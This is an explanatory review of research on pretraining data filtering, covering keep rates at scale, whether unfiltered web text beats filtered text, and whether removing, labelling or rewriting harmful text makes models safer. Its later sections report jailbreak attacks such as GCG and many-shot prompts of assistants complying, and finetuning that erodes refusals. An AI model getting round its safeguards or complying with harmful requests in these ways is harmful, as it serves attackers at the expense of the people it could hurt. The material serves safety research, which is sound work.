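| Compute (operations) | Best of the four rates, Nemotron-CC | Formula, Nemotron-CC | Formula, DCLM-RefinedWeb |
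|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| 10²² | 10% | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 30% | 22% | 10% |

The move to 30% is a prediction for 10²³ operations, about 16 times the compute used by the largest model in the grid (about 6 × 10²¹). The shift from 3% to 10% is better supported, since most of it falls within the range of models trained for BETR.

The choice of benchmarks probably also affects the result. BETR selects text that resembles the ten benchmarks used to compare the keep rates. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, keeping the top 10% of DCLM-RefinedWeb raised the average on those benchmarks from 63.3 to 66.5, but the average on 39 other benchmarks was 44.2 with or without the filter. The best keep rate for the targeted benchmarks may therefore be too strict for a general-purpose model.

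Still, this is better evidence about scale than earlier work provided. Gao showed in 2021 that strict filtering can hurt performance even when no data is repeated, but he trained only one size of model.

### Model size seems to matter more than training length

In the BETR experiments, the best keep rate rose much more gradually when the model stayed at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained for longer. It still moved from 3% to 10%, but it didn't reach 30% at any budget below 10²⁴ operations. The fitted keep rate grew in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power of 0.13, so training the same model on 100 times as much text would raise the best keep rate by a factor of about 1.8. Spending 100 times as much compute on a larger model and more text would raise it by a factor of 3.2.

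The two trends allow a rough estimate of how much model size matters. Suppose the best keep rate is proportional to a power of model size times a power of training length, and that model size and training length each grow with the square root of compute. The exponent for model size must then be about 0.37. A model ten times larger would need a keep rate about 2.3 times as high, while ten times as much training text would multiply the keep rate by only 1.35.

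This matters for small models meant for phones and laptops, which developers often train for far longer than is compute-efficient. Their total compute may be large, so a formula based on it would make the filter too loose.

Repetition, by contrast, would be a reason to loosen the threshold. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, while developers now commonly train on 15 trillion or more. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 24 epochs of the filtered text. The BETR experiments deliberately left out the effect of repetition.

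### Five filters against no filter

Mohri and colleagues studied this situation in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026). They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on each version and on the full pool, repeating the text as often as necessary. They also tuned weight decay so that the usual setting wouldn't put the filtered versions at a disadvantage.

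Filtering helped at low compute, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

The strictest filter leaves only about 14 million of the pool's 670 million tokens, so a poor result for a billion-parameter model is hardly surprising. Mohri and colleagues checked whether the shortage of text explained the result by giving the strictest filter 100 million tokens from a larger crawl. Training on the full pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. That makes the finding less dependent on one extreme case, but 100 million tokens is still very little text for such a model.

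They then compared larger pools with text filtered by the fairly loose rules of RefinedWeb. For a model with 1 billion parameters, these are the points at which the unfiltered pool took the lead:

| Pool size | Epochs over the pool | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | About 1 | 0.67 billion | 0.7 |
| 2 billion | About 3 | 6 billion | 6 |
| 10 billion | About 10 | 100 billion | 100 |

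The pool in the last row is 15 times the size of the first, but the model had to process about 150 times as much text before filtering stopped helping. A common rule for compute-efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter. With the largest pool, a developer would have to train this model on five times as many tokens as the rule recommends before unfiltered text worked better than filtered text.

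The pattern makes sense if the pool's advantage comes largely from a scarcity of filtered text. RefinedWeb's rules left fewer than 100 million tokens of the smallest pool, which is too few to train a model with a billion parameters. A larger pool leaves a larger filtered set, so the model can learn from it for longer before running out of useful text.

Larger models needed fewer epochs to reach the crossing point. A model with 80 million parameters did better with the unfiltered text in the 670-million-token pool, but with 10 billion tokens the researchers neither found nor predicted a crossing point. A small model with plenty of filtered text may therefore never benefit from adding the text that filtering removes.

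This also explains why the finding doesn't contradict the result from Fang and colleagues, whose strictly filtered text performed better after ten epochs in a much larger model. They used about 25 billion filtered tokens and trained for the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Mohri and colleagues found their reversals with either a much smaller amount of filtered text or much longer training.

### Why a larger model can tolerate junk

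Mohri and colleagues also added obviously bad text to the pool, using random text in one set of experiments and documents with shuffled word order in another. For a model with 330 million parameters, adding twice as much shuffled text as there was ordinary text lowered the average loss on held-out Common Crawl text.

A model may still learn from shuffled documents which words appear together. Including them may also reduce memorisation, because the model sees each ordinary document less often in a run of the same length. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, where the model has no context for predicting whether the text will be shuffled.

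Mohri and colleagues explain the tolerance with a simple mathematical model. Imagine a linear model that must learn several tasks from mixed data, where each input makes clear which task it belongs to. The model's *rank*, r, is the number of independent patterns it can represent. If the data contain ρ patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, and r is smaller than ρ, the lowest possible error is:

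error = noise + σ²_{r+1} + σ²_{r+2} + … + σ²_ρ

The model learns the r strongest patterns and misses the rest. If r is at least ρ, only the noise remains.

Suppose the data contain two unrelated patterns, one useful and one junk, that differ only in how often they occur. If junk makes up 70% of the data, the squared strength of the junk pattern is 0.7 and that of the useful pattern is 0.3. A model of rank 1 learns only the junk pattern, but filtering out the junk lets it learn the useful one. A model of rank 2 learns both patterns without the filter.

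This fits the finding that small models need filters more than large ones do. But the mathematics assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the effect of repeating data, which probably explains much of the experimental result. Real web text also doesn't divide neatly into tasks that a model can identify from the input.

These results don't show that harmful text is safe to include, and the same mathematics suggests why. The larger model avoids interference by learning the junk as well as the useful material. If some of the junk were instructions for making a weapon, a model with enough capacity could learn those too without getting worse at anything else. Mohri and colleagues measured prediction loss and ordinary question answering, which test capability. A lower loss on web text may even mean that a model has become better at predicting the harmful parts of that text.

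### When the text is wrong

Mohri and colleagues make an exception for text that is false rather than merely poor. A large model can learn to separate scrambled pages from ordinary ones. It will have more trouble if many otherwise normal pages say that the capital of France is Copenhagen, because nothing in the context shows that the claim is wrong.

They describe this with a second model, in which a language model answers a question by a weighted vote of similar training examples. Let P be the share of the vote for the right answer before filtering. The filter keeps a share c of the examples with the right answer and a share w of those with a wrong one. The improvement in the model's log probability for the right answer is:

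improvement = −log [P + (1 − P) × w / c]

The improvement is positive only if w is smaller than c, so the filter must remove wrong examples at a higher rate than right ones. Three invented filters show how much the starting point matters:

| Right share before (P) | Right examples kept (c) | Wrong examples kept (w) | Right share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 98% |
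| 90% | 1% | 2% | 82% |

The filter helps a lot in the first row because half of the original examples were wrong. It has less to correct in the second row. In the third, a very strict filter removes nearly everything on the subject, including a slightly larger share of the right examples than of the wrong ones, and leaves the model worse off. A quality filter that judges style could do this by removing messy forum posts that are right and keeping well-written pages that are wrong.

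To see how common wrong answers are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for keywords from four MMLU subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each matching document supported or refuted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the answer and 0.23 refuted it. The gap was wider in astronomy, college biology and world religions. Most of the other matching documents were irrelevant, or were related but didn't settle the question.

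This is reassuring for textbook facts, but the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords to make the search practical. Health rumours, disputed history and political claims may have a much lower ratio of true to false pages. A developer who loosens a quality threshold might therefore keep a separate filter for factual errors, if they can build one with high enough precision.

### Would all of Common Crawl beat a filter?

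Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all of Common Crawl, about 240 trillion tokens, would beat training on RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ operations they give as the best current estimate for a leading training run. They call this far from outlandish, citing a forecast of runs with 10²⁹ operations by 2030, but those runs would still be ten times too small.

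The figure comes from two curves. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, following the ratio for DeepSeek V4. The other assumes four epochs of training, based on Muennighoff and colleagues' work on repeated data. Both curves fit the measured points very closely and give similar answers.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. With the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, the two methods imply very different training runs:

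| Assumption | Parameters | Tokens processed | Epochs over Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | About 17 trillion | 10 quadrillion | About 42 |
| Four epochs | About 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

Both methods also start from the same small experiments. The largest pool had 10 billion tokens, so Common Crawl is 24,000 times as large. The experiments together took a little over 20,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed fewer than 10²³ operations in that time, so the prediction is for some ten million times as much compute as the whole study used. A close fit over the measured range is weak evidence that the same curve continues that far.

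Some of the fitted points are themselves predictions. When a run ended before the unfiltered pool took the lead, Mohri and colleagues extended the run's loss curve to estimate when that would have happened. They also found that loss could start rising again after 100 or more epochs, so some of the predicted crossings may never occur.

The four-epoch assumption may be wrong for a model of this size too. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law in which the recommended number of epochs falls as models and datasets grow. Extrapolating it gives four epochs only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained at roughly the standard ratio of tokens to parameters. If the law held at this size, a developer would want fewer than four passes over Common Crawl. By Mohri and colleagues' trend, unfiltered text would then need an even larger model to outperform filtered text.

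A small random sample of the crawl may also not represent the whole. The share of duplicate pages rises with the size of the sample, so much of the 240-trillion-token pool is repeated text. The pool also predates 2023 and contains little AI-generated text, whereas newer crawls presumably contain far more. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge both points and say it is unclear whether AI-generated text would do harm.

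These experiments also did not test what happens after pretraining. Developers then train models to follow instructions and solve problems, and a small advantage in loss might not survive that training. They also commonly change the data mixture during pretraining, for instance by saving the best text for the end, while these experiments used the same mixture throughout. Synthetic text could postpone the crossing point by adding to the supply of good data.

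The direction of the trend is therefore more credible than the date or the compute level. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when compute is scarce, which by their estimate includes every training run to date.

### Evidence since May 2026

The closest follow-up concerns mixture-of-experts models, which Mohri and colleagues left out. These models pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so they can have a great many parameters but use only some of them, the active parameters, for any one token. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such models with ordinary ones of up to 1 billion active parameters.

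The mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive to repetition. Among models with 80 million active parameters, repetition began to hurt their performance at four epochs, while ordinary models could train for about eight without harm. The ordinary models were worse when all the text was fresh but better at 32 epochs. The damage depended mainly on total parameters. Each expert seems to train on a small, fairly fixed subset of the text, which makes memorisation easier.

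Jha and colleagues also mixed raw Common Crawl text with DCLM's filtered text in five proportions, from all raw to all filtered. At the same number of epochs, more raw text always gave a worse model. But DCLM's filter keeps so little of the raw crawl that a training run of the same length would need far more epochs on the filtered text. One pass over raw text gave a better model than 32 passes over strictly filtered text. Jha and colleagues think a filter between these extremes would probably work better than either.

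That comparison used models with only 80 million active parameters and about 1.6 billion training tokens, so it doesn't test the prediction for very large models. It still suggests that developers of mixture-of-experts models should be more careful with strict cut-offs that lead to repetition, because counting only active parameters would make the filtered text look more plentiful than it is. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, reduced the damage from repetition, but no such remedy fully made up for the missing fresh text.

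A developer could look for useful text among the documents that the filter rejects instead of lowering one threshold for everything. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) classifies low-rated web text along several dimensions and tests which combinations train the best models. The search used training runs of 42.8 billion tokens, and the selected combinations ranked in the same order when the researchers trained models on them at larger scales.

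This may be consistent with the BETR finding that the best filter changes with scale, since the best features to filter on could stay the same even if the best share of data to keep changes. In that case, a developer could use small models to choose the scorer and models of several sizes to choose its cut-off.

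## Is a model safer if harmful text is removed, labelled or left in?

The safest choice probably depends on the harm. Removing text works fairly well at keeping a model from learning specific knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious. In recent tests, removal alone was less effective at preventing bad conduct, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests, than keeping some harmful text and then rewriting it, labelling it or correcting the model later. But those tests used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and none compared removal, labelling and inclusion with everything else held equal.

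### The case for each

The argument for removing harmful text is that a model can't reveal what it never learned, which is why Chen and colleagues object to labelling text about weapons. The argument is older for toxic language. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested whether further training could make a model forget toxic text. The model produced less toxic text without a prompt, but prompts could still make it produce some. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) therefore tried filtering at every stage of training, not just the last. It also found that 0.6% of C4, a web dataset, was toxic, although its makers had already filtered it with a list of profanities, insults and slurs.

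Supporters of labelling argue that a model has to recognise harm to avoid it. Labels let it train on harmful examples while learning that they are harmful. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues got their lowest toxicity scores with this approach, and Google used it in part for PaLM 2.

The third option is to leave toxic text in without labels and correct the model afterwards. In an early study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues found that filtering for toxicity made models less toxic but also worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas. Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that a model trained on more toxic text can end up less toxic. They cite earlier findings that safety training mostly bypasses the mechanisms behind toxic output rather than erasing them. They suggest that if the mechanisms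 will remain anyway, it may be better for the model to have a clear concept of toxicity that a developer can find and suppress.

### Why toxic text might help

The argument depends on how models store concepts. A model seems to represent many concepts as directions in a space of numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept i as:

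entanglement(i) = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The result is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose toxicity and informal speech have an overlap of 0.9. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would then also push it 0.9 units away from informal speech, and its writing might become stilted.

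The researchers first trained a toy model with four dimensions and twelve concepts, and made some concepts rare in the data. The rare concepts were highly entangled with others. As the researchers added examples of them, this entanglement fell towards about 0.8, the average for the common concepts. Toxicity might be one of the rare concepts in a filtered dataset.

To test this in real language models, they trained models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the training data grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each step.

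The models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan rose. Li and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to recognise toxic statements. They trained one for each attention head, a part of the model that gathers information from earlier tokens. With 25% 4chan, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than with C4 alone, but more heads were especially good at recognising toxicity, and a developer would want to adjust those heads.

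### Toxicity before and after correction

Li and colleagues corrected the models mainly by *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. They steered the 30 most suitable attention heads at three strengths, and also tried instructing the model to be respectful. Google's Perspective API scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of 3,000 prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

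| Training text | Correction | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
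| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. The advantage is less clear with heavier steering, because the same strength worsened the 4chan model's predictions more. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model gave similar losses, so comparing those two is fairer. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on one set of prompts and slightly more toxic on the other.

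The model trained with 4chan data was also less toxic after other kinds of correction. After preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts was 38.9 for the C4 model and 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan data. Finetuning on good examples reduced toxicity much less, and the 4chan model's advantage was only about two points.

With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the level for C4 alone. With the other two methods, 15% did about as well as 10%, and 20% was worse. Detection of toxicity kept improving up to 25%, so better detection is not enough to make a model easier to correct, perhaps because training on more toxic text also makes the model more likely to produce it. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share for their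 own models by experiment.

C4 contains some toxic text, so the experiment compares training on a little toxic text with training on a lot. If the 0.6% found in 2021 also applies to tokens, even the models with the cleanest data trained on about 120 million toxic tokens. The 4chan models also trained on more text, and the main comparison has no model trained on the same amount of extra harmless text, so some of the improvement could come from the additional data.

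Li and colleagues also tried labels, using two methods that Prabhumoye and colleagues had proposed in 2023. In one, a sentence before each text stated whether it was toxic, and the researchers later prompted the model with the sentence that marked text as non-toxic. Toxicity was 19.0 and 30.1 on the two sets of prompts, and loss was 2.73. Weak steering of the 4chan model did better on all three measures. This may not be a fair test of labelling, because the labelled text, if it was C4, contained few toxic examples to learn from.

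Finally, they attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 92 of 200 requests (46%) for the C4 model and 77 (38.5%) for the 4chan model, a gap that could be due to chance. The 4chan model also had a much higher loss at that steering strength, so some attacks may have failed just because it was writing badly.

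This protection works only if whoever runs the model applies the steering. A company that runs a model on its own servers can steer every reply, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering out. They would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it on clean text.

### Rewriting the harmful text

A developer can also keep the subject matter of harmful text but change how it appears. In *Safety Pretraining*, the researchers graded web documents for harm from 0 to 5 and treated them differently depending on the grade:

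| Grade | Typical content | What the researchers made from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing inappropriate | Nothing; they used the original |
| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol | A version with context and warnings |
| 2 | Minor insults, casual financial or medical advice | A version with context and warnings |
| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence | A version with context and warnings |
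| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm | Refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for crimes | Refusals and moral lessons |

A document gets the highest grade that applies to any part of it, whereas the FineWeb-Edu prompt adds up points. Using the highest grade makes sense for harm because a polite introduction doesn't make a threat any safer.

Two scorers graded each document, and the researchers used the higher grade to miss as little harmful text as possible. In their published test results, GPT-4o-mini had graded 453 of 3,001 documents at 1 or above. The combined scorer flagged 431 of these (95% recall), but it also flagged 671 harmless documents (39% precision). Keeping only documents it graded 0 would therefore have removed 37% of the test set.

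For grades 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the text in formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between friends. Its instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. For example, a web page about postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. For grades 4 and 5, the model wrote dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. It then turned some of these dialogues into articles on the moral point.

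The researchers added these ingredients one at a time to models with 1.7 billion parameters. Every model then received the same kind of chat training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. At that stage the models differed little, since attacks succeeded only 1.6% of the time even on the model trained on raw data. The researchers then finetuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. Ordinary finetuning like this can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

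| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics training | Average on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Grade 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Grade 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 23.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, plus tags and a search that uses them | 8.3% | – |

Removing everything above grade 0 made the model slightly easier to attack. The researchers think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The difference was five points, reported without a margin of error. That is weak evidence on its own, but a later study by some of the same researchers also found that models trained only on safe text did badly.

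Before the tags were added, rewritten text and refusals brought the largest improvements, of 10.2 and 8.5 points. The text of *Safety Pretraining* credits the moral lessons with the largest gain, but by its own figures they brought the smallest of the three. The chart shows a drop of 2.1 points, while the text gives a final rate of 20.0%, which would be a drop of 5.1.

Average general ability barely changed, but some individual scores fell. Adding refusals and moral lessons lowered the GSM8K score from 7.7% to 4.7%, and the model trained on the final mixture scored about two points lower on a trivia test than the one trained on raw data. Small models do poorly on GSM8K, so these differences might not carry over to large ones.

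### Tags inside the text

The tags in the last row are a form of conditional training, but they work differently from the good and bad tokens of 2023. There is only one tag, meaning "potentially unsafe content". The researchers inserted it only in text that the scorer had flagged, with a 5% chance at each position. They also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success.

Because the model learns to predict the tag like any other token, the probability it gives to the tag can serve as a warning. *Safety Pretraining* uses this in a method called SafeBeam. It extends ordinary beam search, which develops several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable:

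1. Extend each continuation with several likely next tokens.
2. For each result, calculate the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the most probable of the remaining continuations and repeat.

Suppose the tag's probabilities for four continuations are 1%, 2%, 20% and 60%. SafeBeam discards the last two and chooses between the others by how natural they are. Because the rule compares continuations with each other and has no fixed threshold, it discards half even when all are harmless and keeps half even when all are harmful.

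Together, tags and SafeBeam reduced attack success from 23.0% to 8.3% (8.4% in the NeurIPS version of the paper). These results don't show how much tags would help without SafeBeam. The tagged models were also trained on some tagged harmful replies during chat training, so that they would keep associating the tag with harm, and this may have contributed to the reduction.

Wrongly flagging harmless text does less damage if the text is tagged than if it is deleted. But too many false alarms would make the tag less informative, and SafeBeam would then also steer away from harmless replies. Minder and colleagues insert comments instead of tags, and a model could learn from these why a passage is harmful and not only that it is.

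Current developers also combine filtering with later safety training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, after safety filtering, Reflection trained a separate copy of the pretrained model on principles the model should follow. It used this copy and another, trained for general ability, as teachers for the final model. The report doesn't compare this approach with leaving the harmful text in.

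### When should safety data enter pretraining?

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a study from early 2026, uses the same safety data (rewritten text, refusals and tags). The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models trained on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of training, then on a mixture that included the safety data. A fourth trained on safe text throughout, which amounts to removing the harmful text.

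With ordinary sampling straight after pretraining, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% worked best. The researchers suggest that a model has to see the tag throughout training to learn exactly what it means, while it may learn ordinary safety lessons better after the basics of language.

Chat training didn't change this pattern much, but finetuning on mathematics made the models differ more. SafeBeam still gave the best protection when the tags had been present from the start. For ordinary sampling, the recommended starting point is about 20% in the text, but 0% or 20% in the caption of the relevant chart. Both suggest that models given safety data starting at 60% lose more of their safety in later finetuning, even though they were among the safest beforehand.

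Starting at 20% or 60% also gave better resistance to GCG attacks than starting at 0% or 100%, but only with SafeBeam. A developer mainly worried about these attacks would therefore choose a different starting point from one mainly worried about the effects of later finetuning.

The study also trained probes to tell safe from harmful text, as Li and colleagues had done. The probes worked better when safety data was introduced earlier, especially with tags. Yet the models whose probes worked best weren't the safest under ordinary sampling. Similarly, with 4chan data, detection kept improving after the models had become harder to correct. A clear internal distinction between safe and harmful text seems useful mainly when a method such as steering or SafeBeam makes use of it.

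Test results are mixed on how much ability a model loses when harmful text is removed. In the timing study, the model with safety data from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the one trained only on safe text. This is consistent with the idea that harmful pages contain useful facts, which rewriting preserves. But in the earlier study, restricting the data to grade 0 lowered the trivia score by less than a point, and adding the rewritten text lowered it further.

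A model that switches earlier is also trained on more safety data, so timing and quantity vary together. The researchers point out that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing has its own effect. But fully separating the two would require giving every model the same amount of safety data and changing only when it appeared.

### Does filtering work for knowledge but not for conduct?

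The results on conduct seem to conflict with the success of filtering out knowledge about biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on knowledge because a model learns each precise fact from a small part of the training data, and can't easily work the fact out if that part is removed. A *propensity*, such as being rude or attempting to comply with any request, needs no precise information, so a model that has never seen an insult aimed at an assistant's user can still put one together from ordinary words.

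They tested half of this idea on two chat models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They attacked both models in several ways and had GPT-4o grade the replies to 250 harmful requests on whether the model tried to comply and whether the answer would have worked.

Filtering made the model only slightly harder to corrupt by finetuning, and much more vulnerable to prompts that began with several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful subjects, protected both models well. With biology, by contrast, filtering held up under retraining, while circuit breaking soon failed.

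Training on false information did little to reduce either kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues taught these chat models to answer harmful requests with plausible but useless instructions, which was largely ineffective. In their biology experiments, they had added scientific papers rewritten to contain errors. These papers slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests they were more likely to improve the model's knowledge than to reduce it. A false article about anthrax still teaches a model which words and ideas belong together. So the success of rewriting in *Safety Pretraining* probably isn't a reason to rewrite weapons papers instead of removing them.

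Other evidence fits the distinction between knowledge and conduct. Removing medical tokens suppressed medical knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee et al. that reached similar conclusions with models of up to 500 million parameters. The distinction also helps explain attacks through the prompt. Filtered models can use biological facts when a prompt contains them, just as they can copy bad conduct from examples. But the biological facts are hard to obtain, unlike examples of bad conduct, which anyone can write.

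Two older results show that filtering can affect a model's conduct. In the 2023 comparison, filtering lowered toxicity and was among the better methods at resisting hostile prompts. Li and colleagues' uncorrected models were also less toxic when they were trained on less toxic text. These results don't contradict the narrower claim that filtering doesn't give *durable* protection once someone has trained a model to chat and another person attacks it, because neither measured that.

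Some harms involve both knowledge and conduct. A model can give useful instructions for a weapon only if it has learned them and does not refuse to share them. Removing the knowledge may also make refusals less accurate, as Lee, Han and Yun's results for virology suggest. A developer might accept less accurate refusals if the alternative is a model that has learned how to make a dangerous virus. It is harder to tell whether filtering would help with hacking, which takes precise knowledge, because a model could learn much of that knowledge from ordinary programming text that no filter would remove.

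### What would refute the hypothesis?

The evidence so far comes from experiments that differ in most respects. The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no chat training, while the models used to test conduct had 1.7 billion parameters and extensive chat training. O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that findings from smaller models apply to large ones.

A better test would train three versions of one model on the same pool of text, with hazardous biology removed from one, the same number of tokens of toxic and compliant text removed from another, and random text removed from the third. All three would then get the same chat training and be tested with the same attacks. The hypothesis predicts that filtering will make it harder for a model to relearn biology but not bad conduct. It would be wrong about conduct if the model trained without toxic text stayed polite and kept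 refusing harmful requests under prompts and finetuning that made the others misbehave.

The case for removing text that teaches dangerous biology would be wrong if stronger models could reconstruct the missing knowledge from permitted sources. It would also be weaker if a model that had learned the biology and then had it suppressed resisted retraining for longer than a filtered model. Circuit breaking did not achieve this, but a future method might.

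The hypothesis also combines precision and rarity, which don't always occur together. O'Brien and colleagues describe dangerous knowledge as both precise and rare in the training data, while rudeness is neither. Perhaps only rarity matters, because a filter can catch nearly all of something that appears in a few thousand documents but not of something that appears everywhere. Researchers could test this by planting a rare kind of conduct, such as an invented style of insult, in a small number of documents. If removing those documents kept the style out permanently, even under attack, then filtering could work against some kinds of conduct. They could also try to filter out a precise fact that appears all over the web, such as the boiling point of water, and see how much of it remains.
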